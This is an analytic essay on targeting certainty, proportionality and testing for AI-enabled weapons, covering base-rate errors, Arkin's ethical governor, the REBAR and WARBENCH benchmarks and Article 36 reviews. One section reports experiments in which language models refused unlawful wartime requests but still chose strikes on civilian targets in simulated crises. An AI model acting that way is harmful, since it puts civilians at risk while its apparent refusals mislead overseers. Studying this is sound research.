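In practice a second look is worth less than this because it is imperfect, and it is worth nothing if it could not change the decision. Delay also does more harm with some targets than with others. A warship with a missile seconds away loses nearly everything by waiting, while a team watching a house that has been quiet for weeks loses very little, so a probability above the threshold does not by itself justify striking the house today.

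### When fighters are rare

The accuracy a manufacturer reports for a classifier is not the *p* in these formulas. In a town of 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters, a classifier that flags 90 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of civilians would flag 18 fighters and 49 civilians. Only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27 per cent, would be right.

If engineers had tested the same classifier on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, about 95 per cent of its flags would have been right. The software is the same in the town, but there are 49 civilians for every fighter there, so even a small error rate produces many wrong flags. Scores that were well calibrated in the test would be far too high in the town. For 95 per cent of its flags to be right there while it still caught 18 fighters, the classifier could mislabel only about one civilian in a thousand, roughly a fiftieth of its current rate.

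More evidence helps, and odds make it easier to see by how much. Before the classifier runs, the odds that a given resident is a fighter are 1 to 49. A flag is 18 times as likely for a fighter as for a civilian, so it raises the odds to 18 to 49. A second flag of the same quality from an independent source would raise them to 324 to 49, a probability of about 87 per cent, and a third such flag would raise the probability above 99 per cent. Independent evidence is hard to get, because a model that reads two images from the same camera will often make the same mistake on both. Evidence that is equally likely for a civilian and a fighter does not change the odds.

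A strike in Mosul, Iraq, on 21 September 2015 seems to have rested on evidence of that last kind. Aircraft from the coalition fighting Islamic State destroyed the Razzo family's homes and killed four people. According to Just Security's account of the coalition's partly redacted report, intelligence, the latest from August, indicated that Islamic State was using a building next to the homes. Drones filmed the homes for 95 minutes over three days, and the footage showed unarmed men opening a gate for cars. Analysts took this for "access control", and did not think the absence of weapons unusual because Islamic State fighters hid theirs. But families open gates for visitors too, so the footage should barely have changed the odds. Yet according to the report, it gave the coalition some confidence in its assessment.

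The report mentions no troops in danger and no sign that fighters were about to escape. Parts of it are still secret, so nobody outside the coalition can say for certain that the strike was unlawful. On the published facts, though, another week of watching would have carried little risk.

### Haque's minimum

The simple threshold puts no limit on what a sufficiently valuable target can justify. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, thinks this is a fatal defect in what he calls the Balancing Approach, under which both the certainty soldiers need and the risks they must run depend on a balance of military and humanitarian considerations. Adil Ahmad Haque, a law professor who also wrote the Just Security article, argues as follows:

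1. Killing is morally worse than letting die, and killing civilians intentionally is worse than killing them unintentionally.
2. The Balancing Approach ignores both differences.
3. As a result, it would in many situations permit soldiers to aim at and kill people who are probably civilians.
4. That is unacceptable, so there must be a minimum of certainty that applies whatever the stakes.

Under the simple formula, if the suspect may be a commander whose death would do four times as much good as a mistaken killing would do harm, the threshold falls to 0.2. An attacker could then shoot someone who is 80 per cent likely to be a civilian.

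Haque's alternative is deontological, meaning it treats some acts as wrong even when they would bring about better results. Under it, soldiers must never intentionally kill anyone they believe to be a civilian or do not reasonably believe to be a combatant. In Just Security, he adds that a reasonable belief requires a clear preponderance of reliable evidence. Above this minimum, soldiers must be more certain when holding fire would do less harm. Schmitt and Schauss summarise his example of a soldier who sees three armed men. The soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents if they threaten nobody at the moment, but only "reasonably confident" if they seem about to attack a similar number of people. If they seem about to attack many more, a reasonable belief is enough.

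Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings non-legal ideas into the law, and that balancing fits state practice better. That counts against his view as a description of current law, but it does not show that the practice is right. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) keeps a minimum standard but replaces reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, because relying on beliefs creates conceptual and practical problems. This would suit AI-enabled weapons, since it is unclear what it would mean for a target recogniser to believe something reasonably. But a bare preponderance is a low standard, since at *p* = 0.51 almost half of the people killed would be civilians.

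The same article argues that Haque counts the difference between killing and letting die twice if he uses it both to set the minimum certainty and to raise the requirement above that minimum. This may not be a mistake, because the same moral difference could be relevant to both. The minimum determines whom a soldier may never shoot, while the scale above it determines how much more certainty a soldier needs when less is at stake. The article argues more convincingly that soldiers owe special duties to one another, so letting a comrade die may be worse than letting a stranger die, which would narrow the gap between killing and letting die.

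This matters most when reducing doubt is dangerous. In Haque's view, soldiers must either take the risks needed to reach the required certainty or hold their fire. They must then take further precautions unless these would raise their own risk substantially more than they would lower the risk to civilians. Suppose a scout could identify the men at the guns by moving closer. If this raised the scout's chance of dying by 2 percentage points and lowered the chance of killing a civilian by 5, the scout would have to go. If it raised the scout's risk by 10 points and lowered the civilian's by 1, the scout could stay back, provided the evidence was already good enough to permit a strike.

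By contrast, Britain and France read the doubt rule as putting a commander's duty to protect troops ahead of the benefit of the doubt. Commanders do have that duty, and holding fire can be dangerous too. But the case for shooting early is weaker when a drone can take a closer look, because the attacker then risks a machine instead of a scout. An uncrewed AI-enabled weapon should therefore often have to wait where a frightened soldier could reasonably shoot, unless the delay puts people nearby in danger.

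### Lazar's case against a fixed threshold

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, also wants a deontological answer. He observes in *In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) that few deontologists have explained how to apply their theories to killing when the relevant facts are uncertain. He considers requiring a fixed level of certainty, like the criminal law's proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and fitting deontological duties into decision theory, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. He concludes that the fixed threshold faces insurmountable obstacles and that decision theory is much more promising than deontologists and their critics have assumed.

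A fixed threshold can easily give the wrong answer. A threshold of 0.95 would forbid shooting someone who is 94 per cent likely to be about to bomb a crowded market, yet allow shooting a sleeping person who is 96 per cent likely to be an army cook. The result also depends on whether strikes are judged separately or together. Ten strikes, each with a 0.96 probability that the target is lawful, would all pass if judged separately. If a commander approves all ten as a single plan, the chance that every target is lawful is only about 66 per cent, and the plan fails. This problem arises in practice because some targeting software presents lists of targets for approval.

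Decision theory avoids both problems because it has no fixed threshold. It accounts for the duty not to kill the innocent by giving much more weight to killing an innocent person than to failing to save one. Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that deontologists should not object to anything central to simple decision theory. In other work, Lazar argues that a killing is more wrong the more probable it was that the victim was not liable to attack. On that view, shooting the farmer on weak evidence wrongs him more than doing so on strong evidence. The *h* in the simple formula would then increase as *p* fell, making doubtful strikes even harder to justify.

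One objection is that the farmer's right to life does not become a tenth as strong because a camera makes him look 90 per cent likely to be a gunner. A deontologist can reply that an army unwilling to take any risk of killing an innocent person could never fight, even to save the port, so anyone who rejects pacifism has to accept some risk. Multiplying by probability also affects only what the officer may do, so the farmer keeps his full right and the strike still wrongs him.

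That reply seems right, but it does not answer Haque, because a large enough benefit outweighs any finite harm, however heavily one weights the harm. The most defensible position probably draws on both views. It would require a minimum level of certainty about each person an attacker aims at and, above that minimum, weigh what is at stake. Because the minimum applies to each person separately, it does not matter whether ten strikes count as one act or ten. However, the minimum does not limit the total number of mistakes.

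### One threshold and a thousand strikes

An officer who attacks once at *p* = 0.9 takes a one-in-ten chance of killing the wrong person. An army that makes 1,000 such attacks should expect 100 errors. American forces attacked that many targets on the first day of the Iran war, though *p* was presumably higher for most of them. In the case of the farmer, the officer could honestly say that the evidence pointed the other way, but a commander who approves 1,000 attacks at 0.9 cannot say this about the whole list, because the evidence makes it practically certain that some of the targets are civilians.

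With *h* = 9*b*, 900 rightful strikes do 900*b* of good and 100 wrongful ones do 900*b* of harm, so the campaign does no net good. The threshold is the point at which attacking is no better than holding fire, so a campaign is worthwhile only if most of its targets are well above it. If software fills the list with targets just over the threshold, the campaign will do little net good. The benefit of each strike is also likely to fall as the campaign goes on, since destroying the nine-hundredth gun usually matters less than destroying the tenth. Each wrongful killing remains as bad as the first, so the threshold should rise as the list grows.

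Armies may also be poor at counting their own errors. Just Security cites the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, who investigated more than 100 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017. One in five strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some of the dead were near real targets, but many seem to have died because faulty intelligence led the coalition to mistake civilians for fighters. A commander who trusted the official figures would have thought the existing standard of certainty much safer than it was.

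### When a machine's output justifies a belief

An operator who reads "0.95" on a screen needs some reason to trust the figure. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) applies the philosophical theory of knowledge to this problem. On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief. A soldier may correctly believe that a man is a civilian because the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières is treating him. But the charity also treats fighters, so the soldier is right by luck.

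Justification can fail in subtler ways. Devitt imagines a combatant in a tank whose usually reliable data feed shows people walking in front of the target building. The enemy has planted the data, but civilians happen to be outside anyway. The combatant has good reason to believe civilians are there, and the belief is true, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge. Devitt considers a condition proposed by the philosopher Robert Nozick, that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. The combatant fails this condition because the planted data would have shown civilians even if the street had been empty.

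The same condition is also a good check on a targeting recommendation. An operator can ask whether the system would still have flagged this person if he were a civilian. In Mosul the answer was yes, since a family's gate would have looked the same on the footage. The check also distinguishes between cases that receive the same score. A model might give one man a 0.95 probability of being a fighter because nearly everyone who uses a certain road at night is one, and give another man the same probability because footage shows him loading an artillery gun. A civilian on that road would have received the same score as the first man, but few civilians load artillery.

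Modern recognisers are often too complex for anyone to explain a particular output. For such cases, Devitt turns to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot explain the process. People trust thermometers on this basis. But a recogniser is reliable only in certain conditions, and establishing its error rate in those conditions is a large task.

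Devitt would let a drone act on degrees of belief for low-risk tasks such as navigation, but would require knowledge and appropriate human input before it used lethal force. A drone that normally confirms a target with its own camera, an operator and outside intelligence may have to withdraw if jamming leaves it with only the camera. Devitt also expects authorities to demand much greater competence from an autonomous weapon than from a soldier, because one flaw can recur in thousands of copies.

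A weapon cannot test whether it has knowledge, because knowledge requires truth and the weapon has only evidence when it fires. But it can check whether its usual sources are working, whether they are independent and whether conditions resemble those it was tested in. Devitt's example of a system that meets a high standard is the Phalanx gun. Its criteria of speed, range and heading fit almost nothing except an incoming weapon, whereas no similar criteria exist for deciding whether a man beside a shed is a target.

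### Setting the threshold and showing it

If nobody deliberately chooses a threshold, an engineer's default becomes the army's policy on killing civilians by mistake. The commander decides how much risk of a wrong strike to accept, so the commander should also set the threshold for each mission and type of target. The armed forces should set a minimum threshold that people in the field can raise but not lower. The software should not recommend any strikes until somebody has entered a threshold under their own name.

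A system also needs a lower threshold for deciding whom to look at more closely. In the town of 1,000 people, the classifier's 67 flags might be a reasonable list for further surveillance but a terrible one for strikes. Designers should keep the two lists separate and require new evidence before moving a name from one to the other.

Operators should see, beside every recommendation, the threshold, who set it, the probability that the target is a fighter, and the share of people in the area whom the calculation assumes to be fighters. When that share is a guess, the screen should show how the probability would change if the guess were wrong. It should also show when the next surveillance pass is due and how likely the target is to leave before then, so that operators can consider waiting.

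A commander approving a whole list also needs the expected number of wrongful strikes, which the software can calculate by adding up 1 − *p* for every target. For 200 targets with an average probability of 0.97, that number is six. A commander who thinks six is too many can raise the threshold or order another look, and the system should record the decision either way.

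## Weighing civilian harm, and programming moral limits

An attacker can be certain that a target is military and still have no right to strike it. The attacker may have clearly identified the guns shelling a port, for example, but a bomb dropped on them might also kill a family living nearby. The rule of proportionality, which forbids excessive civilian harm, covers such cases. Engineers have tried for almost twenty years to build this and similar rules into weapons.

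### An estimate and a weighing

Suppose the defenders want to bomb the ammunition store behind the guns, and a family of five lives nearby. The commander needs forecasts of the harm to civilians, including deaths, injuries and damaged homes, and of how losing the store would affect the guns. The commander also needs to know the alternatives, because the duty to take precautions rules out a method of attack when another feasible method would gain a similar advantage with less harm to civilians.

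Say the family is at home with probability 0.9 at night and 0.2 at midday. A large bomb would kill each person at home with probability 0.6, and a small one with probability 0.1.

| Option | Chance of destroying the store | Expected deaths in the family |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb at night | 90% | 5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 2.7 |
| Small bomb at midday | 70% | 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1 |

Every number here is an estimate that better data could improve. Software could infer the family's routine from drone footage or model the blast more accurately, and analysts could compare the forecast with what happened. But the commander still has to decide whether an extra 20 percentage points of success are worth 2.6 more expected deaths. Military success and civilian deaths are different kinds of things, and states have never agreed on a scale for comparing them.

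One way to get a scale is to count the lives an attack would save as well as those it would take. Haque, whom Chapa quotes, holds that attackers must predict both the harm an attack will prevent and the harm it will do. If destroying the store would save ten people in the port, the commander can compare ten deaths prevented with 2.7 caused. This makes the problem more manageable, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh the lives of the army's own soldiers against those of the other side's civilians, and how much worse it is to kill than to fail to save. The treaty also uses the word "excessive", which does not simply mean "larger".

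*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes that an autonomous weapon simulate many scenarios to calculate the weights for proportionality and for protecting its own side's forces, then decide whether to fire. Methods of this kind typically give more weight to whatever differs most between the options. If every possible attack would kill about the same number of civilians, those deaths would hardly affect which attack the weapon chose. That may be harmless when choosing between attacks, but such a method cannot settle whether any attack is justified.

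### Collateral damage estimates and casualty limits

Armed forces call the forecast of civilian harm a collateral damage estimate. In outline, analysts check what surrounds the target and work out how far a given weapon could hurt people or damage buildings. They list the buildings within that distance. If one of them is a house, they try a smaller warhead, a different fuse, another angle of approach or another hour. For the harm they cannot avoid, they estimate from each building's use and the time of day how many people will be inside:

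expected civilian deaths = Σ (people in building i × chance of death there)

AI can improve the inputs to a civilian harm estimate, for example by counting the people who enter a building. The estimate is least reliable for people in the street, bombs that miss and secondary explosions, which matter a great deal when the target is an ammunition store. Any mistake about what a building is also makes the estimate less accurate. At Minab, an estimate based on the old database entry would have counted the people inside the school as members of the Revolutionary Guard.

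American forces have combined such estimates with preset limits. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, describes one such limit, the "non-combatant casualty value", relying on the legal scholar Gregory McNeal's research into leaked documents and testimony. If a strike was expected to kill more civilians than this value, it needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. The value was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and reportedly 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. Drinkall notes that it is not a legal standard.

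Such a limit leaves out the military advantage, so it is not a proportionality judgment. A strike on a parked lorry that would probably kill 29 people falls below a limit of 30, although almost anyone would call those deaths excessive. In 1998, President Clinton removed a tannery owned by Osama bin Laden from a list of targets. As Chapa recounts from the 9/11 Commission's report, Clinton saw little point in killing uninvolved people without doing bin Laden significant harm. His objection would have held even if only a few workers had been likely to die, because the gain was so small.

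A limit on expected deaths also treats ten certain deaths the same as a one-in-ten chance of a hundred, and it ignores deaths from earlier strikes. It is a reasonable way to decide which strikes need a decision from someone more senior. It becomes dangerous when staff treat an estimate below the limit as approval to strike, which is the main worry about the casualty limits reported in Gaza.

### Chapa's case for better prediction

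Chapa's argument for a duty to improve commanders' evidence is clearest for proportionality. Suppose a commander can reach an objective by plan A, which seems likely to kill ten civilians, or by plan B, which seems likely to kill a hundred. The objective would justify ten deaths but not a hundred, so the commander chooses A. The evidence turns out to be misleading, and A kills a hundred people where B would have killed ten. The commander did nothing blameworthy, but an accurate forecast would have prevented ninety deaths. Better forecasts therefore reduce the harm done by commanders who mean to obey the proportionality rule, and the armed forces can improve those forecasts long before a commander has to decide.

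Chapa does not think uncertainty makes the rule unworkable. In the Second World War, half the bombs on a typical American raid fell more than about 1,200 feet from the aiming point. Laser guidance cut that distance to about 25 feet during the Vietnam War. In both wars, commanders had to judge an attack by what their weapons would probably do in real conditions.

Deep learning reverses some of this progress because neither its developers nor its users can predict exactly what a network will output. Chapa concludes that armed forces must reduce the uncertainty they introduce by using AI. He proposes using networks whose workings users can follow and teaching commanders how networks function. He argues that practice with the tool isn't enough, because someone can become skilled with it without learning when it fails.

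The duty seems right, but his remedy is less certain. A commander planning an air strike needs to know how often bombs miss and where the misses land, and Chapa says nobody needs to understand optics to use a laser-guided missile. By the same reasoning, a table of a recogniser's errors in rain, at dusk and among parked cars would probably help a commander more than a course on neural networks. The course would still help them see why the error rates may differ in a new place. His argument also depends on commanders using better forecasts to do less harm. An army could instead use them to approve strikes in crowded streets that it would once have ruled out, and total harm could rise even as each strike became more precise.

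### Arkin's ethical governor

Between 2007 and 2009, Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues worked on a program to stop a robot from firing unlawfully. The US Army Research Office supported the work. Arkin called the program an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within a safe range of speeds. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out, and it handles each proposal in five steps.

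1. **Evidence.** The governor receives the proposed attack, what the sensors have identified and with what certainty, the boundaries of the mission and any outside intelligence. It turns these into statements such as "target is within the kill zone".
2. **Certainty.** If the identification falls below a threshold set before the mission, the robot may not fire. It can move to get a better view.
3. **Prohibitions.** The governor checks a permanent list of rules from the law of war and a temporary list from the mission's rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack and reports which one.
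4. **Obligations.** Even if nothing forbids the attack, the robot may fire only if an order requires it, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged".
5. **Harm.** The governor searches through weapons and release points for a combination that keeps civilian harm within the level allowed for a target of that importance. If there is none, it blocks the attack.

In short, the robot may fire only if

certainty ≥ threshold, and no prohibition applies, and an obligation applies, and expected harm ≤ the limit for that target

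An operator can override the governor by changing which rules are active, though changes to the permanent list need two-key permission. A separate component, the responsibility advisor, shows operators what they are taking responsibility for.

The team tested the governor on a simulated drone that by default attacked any enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery inside its kill zone and proposes to attack. The governor records that the target is identified, inside the zone and close to a cemetery, which the software classes as a cultural landmark. It then blocks the attack under a rule against attacking near cultural property.

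Many people would agree with the result, but the rule behind it does not closely match the law. The law protects the cemetery from attack but not fighters standing in it. Their attacker would still have to consider the graves and any civilian mourners, whom the rule leaves out. An enemy who learned the rule could park its trucks among the graves. Somebody also had to decide how many metres count as "close".

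The final step is the one that deals with proportionality. The prototype used a table to set the highest level of collateral damage it would accept:

| Military importance of the target | Highest collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

These values were hypothetical. Because the table includes the target's importance, it comes closer to proportionality than a single casualty limit does. But whoever filled in the table did the weighing in advance, without knowing the particular case, and the governor does none. The table sets no limit on harm for targets in the bottom row.

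In another scenario, the drone finds a convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejects every release point that would damage either building and chooses one for a 500-pound bomb that may kill the people in the taxi. It tries the most effective weapon first and stops at the first one whose harm is acceptable, so it never compares the bomb with the drone's four missiles. The bomb has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy and could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. Each missile has a 20 per cent chance of success and a 20-foot radius. If the shots were independent, firing all four would have about a 59 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.8⁴). A commander might well accept the lower chance to spare the passengers.

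### Four hard cases

Arkin's team designed the governor to block an attack if an identified enemy has surrendered, and the robot then alerts friendly forces to take a prisoner. Surrender can be hard to detect. A man who walks towards a drone with his hands up is an easy case, but one who drops his rifle and keeps running may be giving up or going to fetch a machine gun. There may also be no friendly forces within fifty kilometres, and the program does not specify what the robot should do if the man then picks his rifle back up.

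The same branch covers fighters incapacitated by wounds. From above, an unconscious man looks much like a sniper who is lying still. A second look with a thermal camera may not distinguish them, because both are warm.

A child with a rifle is a harder case, even if recognition is perfect. A child who is firing at soldiers is taking a direct part in the fighting, so the law does not forbid shooting back, but many soldiers would first take cover, shout or wait. Programmers could prohibit attacks on anyone who appears to be under 15, but this might leave troops defenceless against an armed group that recruits children. The governor could then permit the shot, block it or require a new plan, but a new plan would help only if the other software could produce a less harmful one.

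A civilian vehicle is a lawful target only while its military use, or intended military use, makes it one. A farmer's pickup that carried troops yesterday may be carrying vegetables today. The governor handles such changes fairly well because it rebuilds its evidence for every proposed attack. But that evidence can include outside intelligence, and if an undated record lists a "vehicle used by enemy", the governor's logic will treat that use as current.

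### Whether moral rules can be coded

In the cases of the surrendering and wounded fighters, the governor has a suitable rule but may lack the facts to apply it. Its designers acknowledged that accurate recognition despite the fog of war was a major assumption, but they expected it to become possible. According to Bellaby's *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (2021), the roboticist Noel Sharkey disagreed, arguing that the available sensors might show that something is human but little else. Recognition has improved a great deal since then, but even a sharper image often fails to show whether someone is a lawful target.

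The governor only blocks attacks, so if engineers add it to a weapon and change nothing else, the weapon will not attack anyone it would otherwise have spared. But a commander who kept the older version in the desert might send the new one into a town because it has a governor.

The other objection is that rules cannot replace moral judgment, even with perfect information. Bellaby points out that programmers would first have to choose an ethical theory. Kant's ethics would give them absolute prohibitions, while utilitarianism would have them weigh gains against losses, and the two conflict. Arkin's solution was to code the law of war and the rules of engagement, which states and commanders have already written. Bellaby answers that even the law is arguably not detailed enough for a program. He has a point, because a programmer can look up which buildings are hospitals but not how much civilian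 harm is "excessive". *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) adds that a machine can technically follow its orders and still do something that people would find appalling.

Bellaby also argues that a weapon that can only follow its program leaves people responsible for attacks they cannot foresee or stop, while one that could reflect on its instructions and reject them would be too unpredictable for an army to use. Armies do use soldiers, who can also reject orders, but a soldier who refuses to shoot a child usually does so for reasons the army shares. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a machine would refuse for reasons the army shares.

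The strength of these objections depends on what the rules are for. An incomplete list of prohibitions can still prevent some wrongful deaths, but a list of conditions that are together sufficient for killing someone has to be complete, because the weapon will attack in any case that the list's writers overlooked. If a person must approve each attack, the governor is an additional safeguard and the objections matter little. On an autonomous weapon, passing the governor's checks is the final permission to attack. Arkin designed it for this use, where the objections are much stronger. Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* reported doubts about whether the Defense Department would ever adopt it.

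In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs in September 2026, the political theorist Elke Schwarz rejects the question of what would make weapons legally compliant. She argues that people should instead ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future. Her question is important, but a government that decides to keep such weapons still has to work out how to make them comply with the law.

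### Measuring ethical difficulty

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has a programme called ASIMOV, after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, for measuring how well autonomous weapons can follow human ethical norms. It aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it, and does not build weapons. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin and the software company Kitware. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." ASIMOV measures systems against "military operational values", and adherence to the commander's intent is a key part of these, so a weapon could score well while carrying out the intent of a bad commander.

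DARPA's *ASIMOV* page lists aims but no results. The best public evidence of progress is a benchmark in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a DARPA-funded paper published in May. The paper does not name the programme, but Kitware and Duality Robotics staff co-wrote it, and Duality AI (2025) had announced that it was working with Kitware on ASIMOV.

REBAR divides five principles, such as "responsible" and "governable", into 135 things a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detected a certain vehicle. Each gets a difficulty from 0 to 100. In the paper's example for detecting vehicles, the difficulty is the lowest of four ratings, for time of day, rain, fog and altitude. A drone flying at maximum height through the thickest fog, eight hours from noon, would get a difficulty of only 10 if it wasn't raining. Using the lowest rating stops developers from claiming too much credit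 for a success, but it can make a failure look worse than it was.

The score of a node higher in the tree is the lowest difficulty among the tests the system passed, and its confidence is the share of tests passed. In the paper's example, the system passes tests rated 30, 80 and 50 on its first run and scores 30 with 100 per cent confidence. On the second run it fails the easiest test, which raises its score to 50 and lowers its confidence to 66 per cent, so a buyer who read only the scores would prefer the worse run.

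Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated drone that searched for targets such as mobile radars and marked them. They varied the drone's direction of approach, how well hidden the targets were, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were. The drone classified civilians, enemies and objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in the configurations rated easy, and they concluded that it should not be deployed where bystanders are likely.

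This drone could recognise civilians in the simulation but did not act on the information, which is the opposite of the problem Sharkey described. The paper's listed conditions for engaging a target cover detection confidence, repeated views and consistent labels, but not bystanders. A single prohibition of Arkin's kind might have corrected much of the behaviour. The test was useful because it exposed the omission before anyone built the drone.

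REBAR's grades of ethical difficulty mostly reflect how hard the task is to carry out. The easiest grade covers finding an object in an open field on a clear day, and the hardest covers finding one among clutter in the rain. The case of the child with the rifle would therefore be graded as easy in good weather.

### Language models and the law of war

Unlike Arkin's approach, language models don't need anyone to code each rule, because they have learned from a vast amount of writing about law and morality. They can often explain proportionality well. Researchers have begun to test whether they also apply it.

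Models are good at refusing openly unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 prompts requesting help with violations of the law of war, such as advice on attacking civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o refused over 98 per cent. According to the framework, these refusals are fragile and may not last through long exchanges or when models act more independently.

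Drinkall's experiment supports that warning. He had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 act as nations in 90 simulated crises, choosing actions turn by turn. All three chose some civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models' strikes on civilian and dual-use sites, such as power stations, implied an average of 16.5 civilian deaths in the early turns and 27.7 in the late ones. GPT-4o had refused almost every unlawful request in the other experiment. It seems that a model can refuse to commit a crime when asked and still choose a similar act from a menu while pursuing a goal. Drinkall tested ordinary commercial models that have since been superseded, and he does not claim that military versions would behave the same way.

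Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names and had experts in military law annotate them. The scenarios include human shields, cultural sites and military targets beside protected buildings. The legal score is

compliance = compliant decisions / chances to break the law

Of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92 per cent and the small Llama-3.2-3B scored 31 per cent. Even the strong models sometimes misjudged proportionality. Performance fell sharply when models had less information or were compressed to fit small computers, while asking them to reason step by step reduced violations. A jammed drone would face the worst of these conditions together, with little information and only the small model on board.

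Newer models would probably score higher, but a perfect score would not show that a model can weigh civilian lives. A benchmark needs an answer key, so it works best on cases where experts agree. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) takes its 519 prompts from American doctrine on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, so a model that does well on it has learned that doctrine. An answer key cannot settle the hardest proportionality decisions, because conscientious military lawyers would disagree about them.

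### Dividing the work between software and commander

Designers should display the estimate of civilian harm separately from the weighing of that harm against military advantage. The software can show expected civilian deaths as a range, along with the worst plausible outcome, the age of the data and the number of people assumed to be in each building. It should not combine this estimate with the military advantage into a single "proportionality score", because that would hide someone's choice of weights. Before seeing the estimate, the commander should state in writing what the strike is meant to achieve and how much civilian harm that would justify, so that the estimate does not influence the answer.

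A casualty limit should only stop a strike or send it to someone more senior. A strike below the limit still needs its own judgment, and the software should keep a running total for the whole operation so that many small approvals do not add up unnoticed. It should also show the least harmful option with a reasonable chance of success, even when a more powerful weapon falls within the limit. For Arkin's convoy, the commander would have seen the four missiles, with a 59 per cent chance of success, beside the bomb, with a 90 per cent chance and the taxi's passengers listed among its casualties.

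Clear-cut prohibitions, such as those protecting hospitals and people who have surrendered, belong in a simple program separate from the model that finds targets, so that one error does not disable both. Anyone on the crew should be able to block an attack, but lifting a prohibition should require two named people and a written reason. A language model can search for a clinic that the staff have overlooked or draft the case against a strike, but it should not be able to approve a strike that the program has blocked.

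## Testing a weapon for conditions nobody can foresee

A threshold for attack or a forecast of civilian deaths is only as reliable as the error rates it is based on. Armed forces measure these error rates in tests, which can't cover the unforeseen conditions that arise in war.

### Reliability, predictability and explainability

*Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) quotes an engineering definition of reliability as the probability that a system will work satisfactorily for a given time under specified conditions. A weapon is predictable if its users can foresee what it will do, and explainable if they can find out why it acted as it did. A weapon can have one of these qualities and lack another.

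An anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest radio source in front of it. Its users can foresee this and can explain every hit. But the missile generally cannot distinguish a military radar from a civilian transmitter, so it is unreliable near an airport even though it is predictable and explainable. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article on military ethics, blames the people who fire it there. It also points out that combat assault dogs can be highly reliable although nobody can see how a dog reaches a decision. A dog's owner can predict what it will do much better than a stranger can, so predictability depends partly on the user.

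The article adds that a system nobody can predict can hardly count as reliable, which seems too strong. Suppose a recogniser labels 995 out of 1,000 vehicles correctly and nobody has found a pattern in its five mistakes. The commander knows how often it will fail but not when. Engineers who examine the data afterwards may be able to explain a mistake none of them foresaw, for instance by finding that a tractor's hot exhaust looked like a gun barrel.

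### The legal review of new weapons

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A review can therefore end in refusal, approval or approval with conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes fighters from civilians well when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but much less well at speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist that limits its use to the easier conditions.

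More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but a 2019 count that Buchan cites found fewer than 20 countries known to review their weapons. The United States and Israel have not joined but still carry out reviews, which the United States says it does as a matter of policy. Most reviews are secret, so outsiders cannot check how thorough they are.

Buchan argues that Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" are "means of warfare" and need review because they help people choose targets, even though people make the final decision. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so targeting software that merely advises people could go unreviewed.

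Machine learning makes these reviews harder because the army may soon use a different version of the software from the one reviewed. Lawyers disagree about when a changed weapon counts as new. Buchan would require another review only after a material change, such as letting defensive cyber software attack enemy networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require one. Australia plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their service life.

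Buchan's test works for changes that people can see. But retraining a recogniser on a thousand new images may change which trucks it labels as launchers without changing its official function, and engineers have to test it to find out whether the change is material. A weapon that keeps learning in the field is even harder to review, because reviewers would have to anticipate everything it could learn before their next visit. Copies with different experiences would also become different weapons.

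### How many tests are enough

Suppose an army wants to show that a recogniser mistakes a civilian vehicle for a gun less than once in 1,000 encounters. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* trials without a mistake would be 0.999ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower, engineers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

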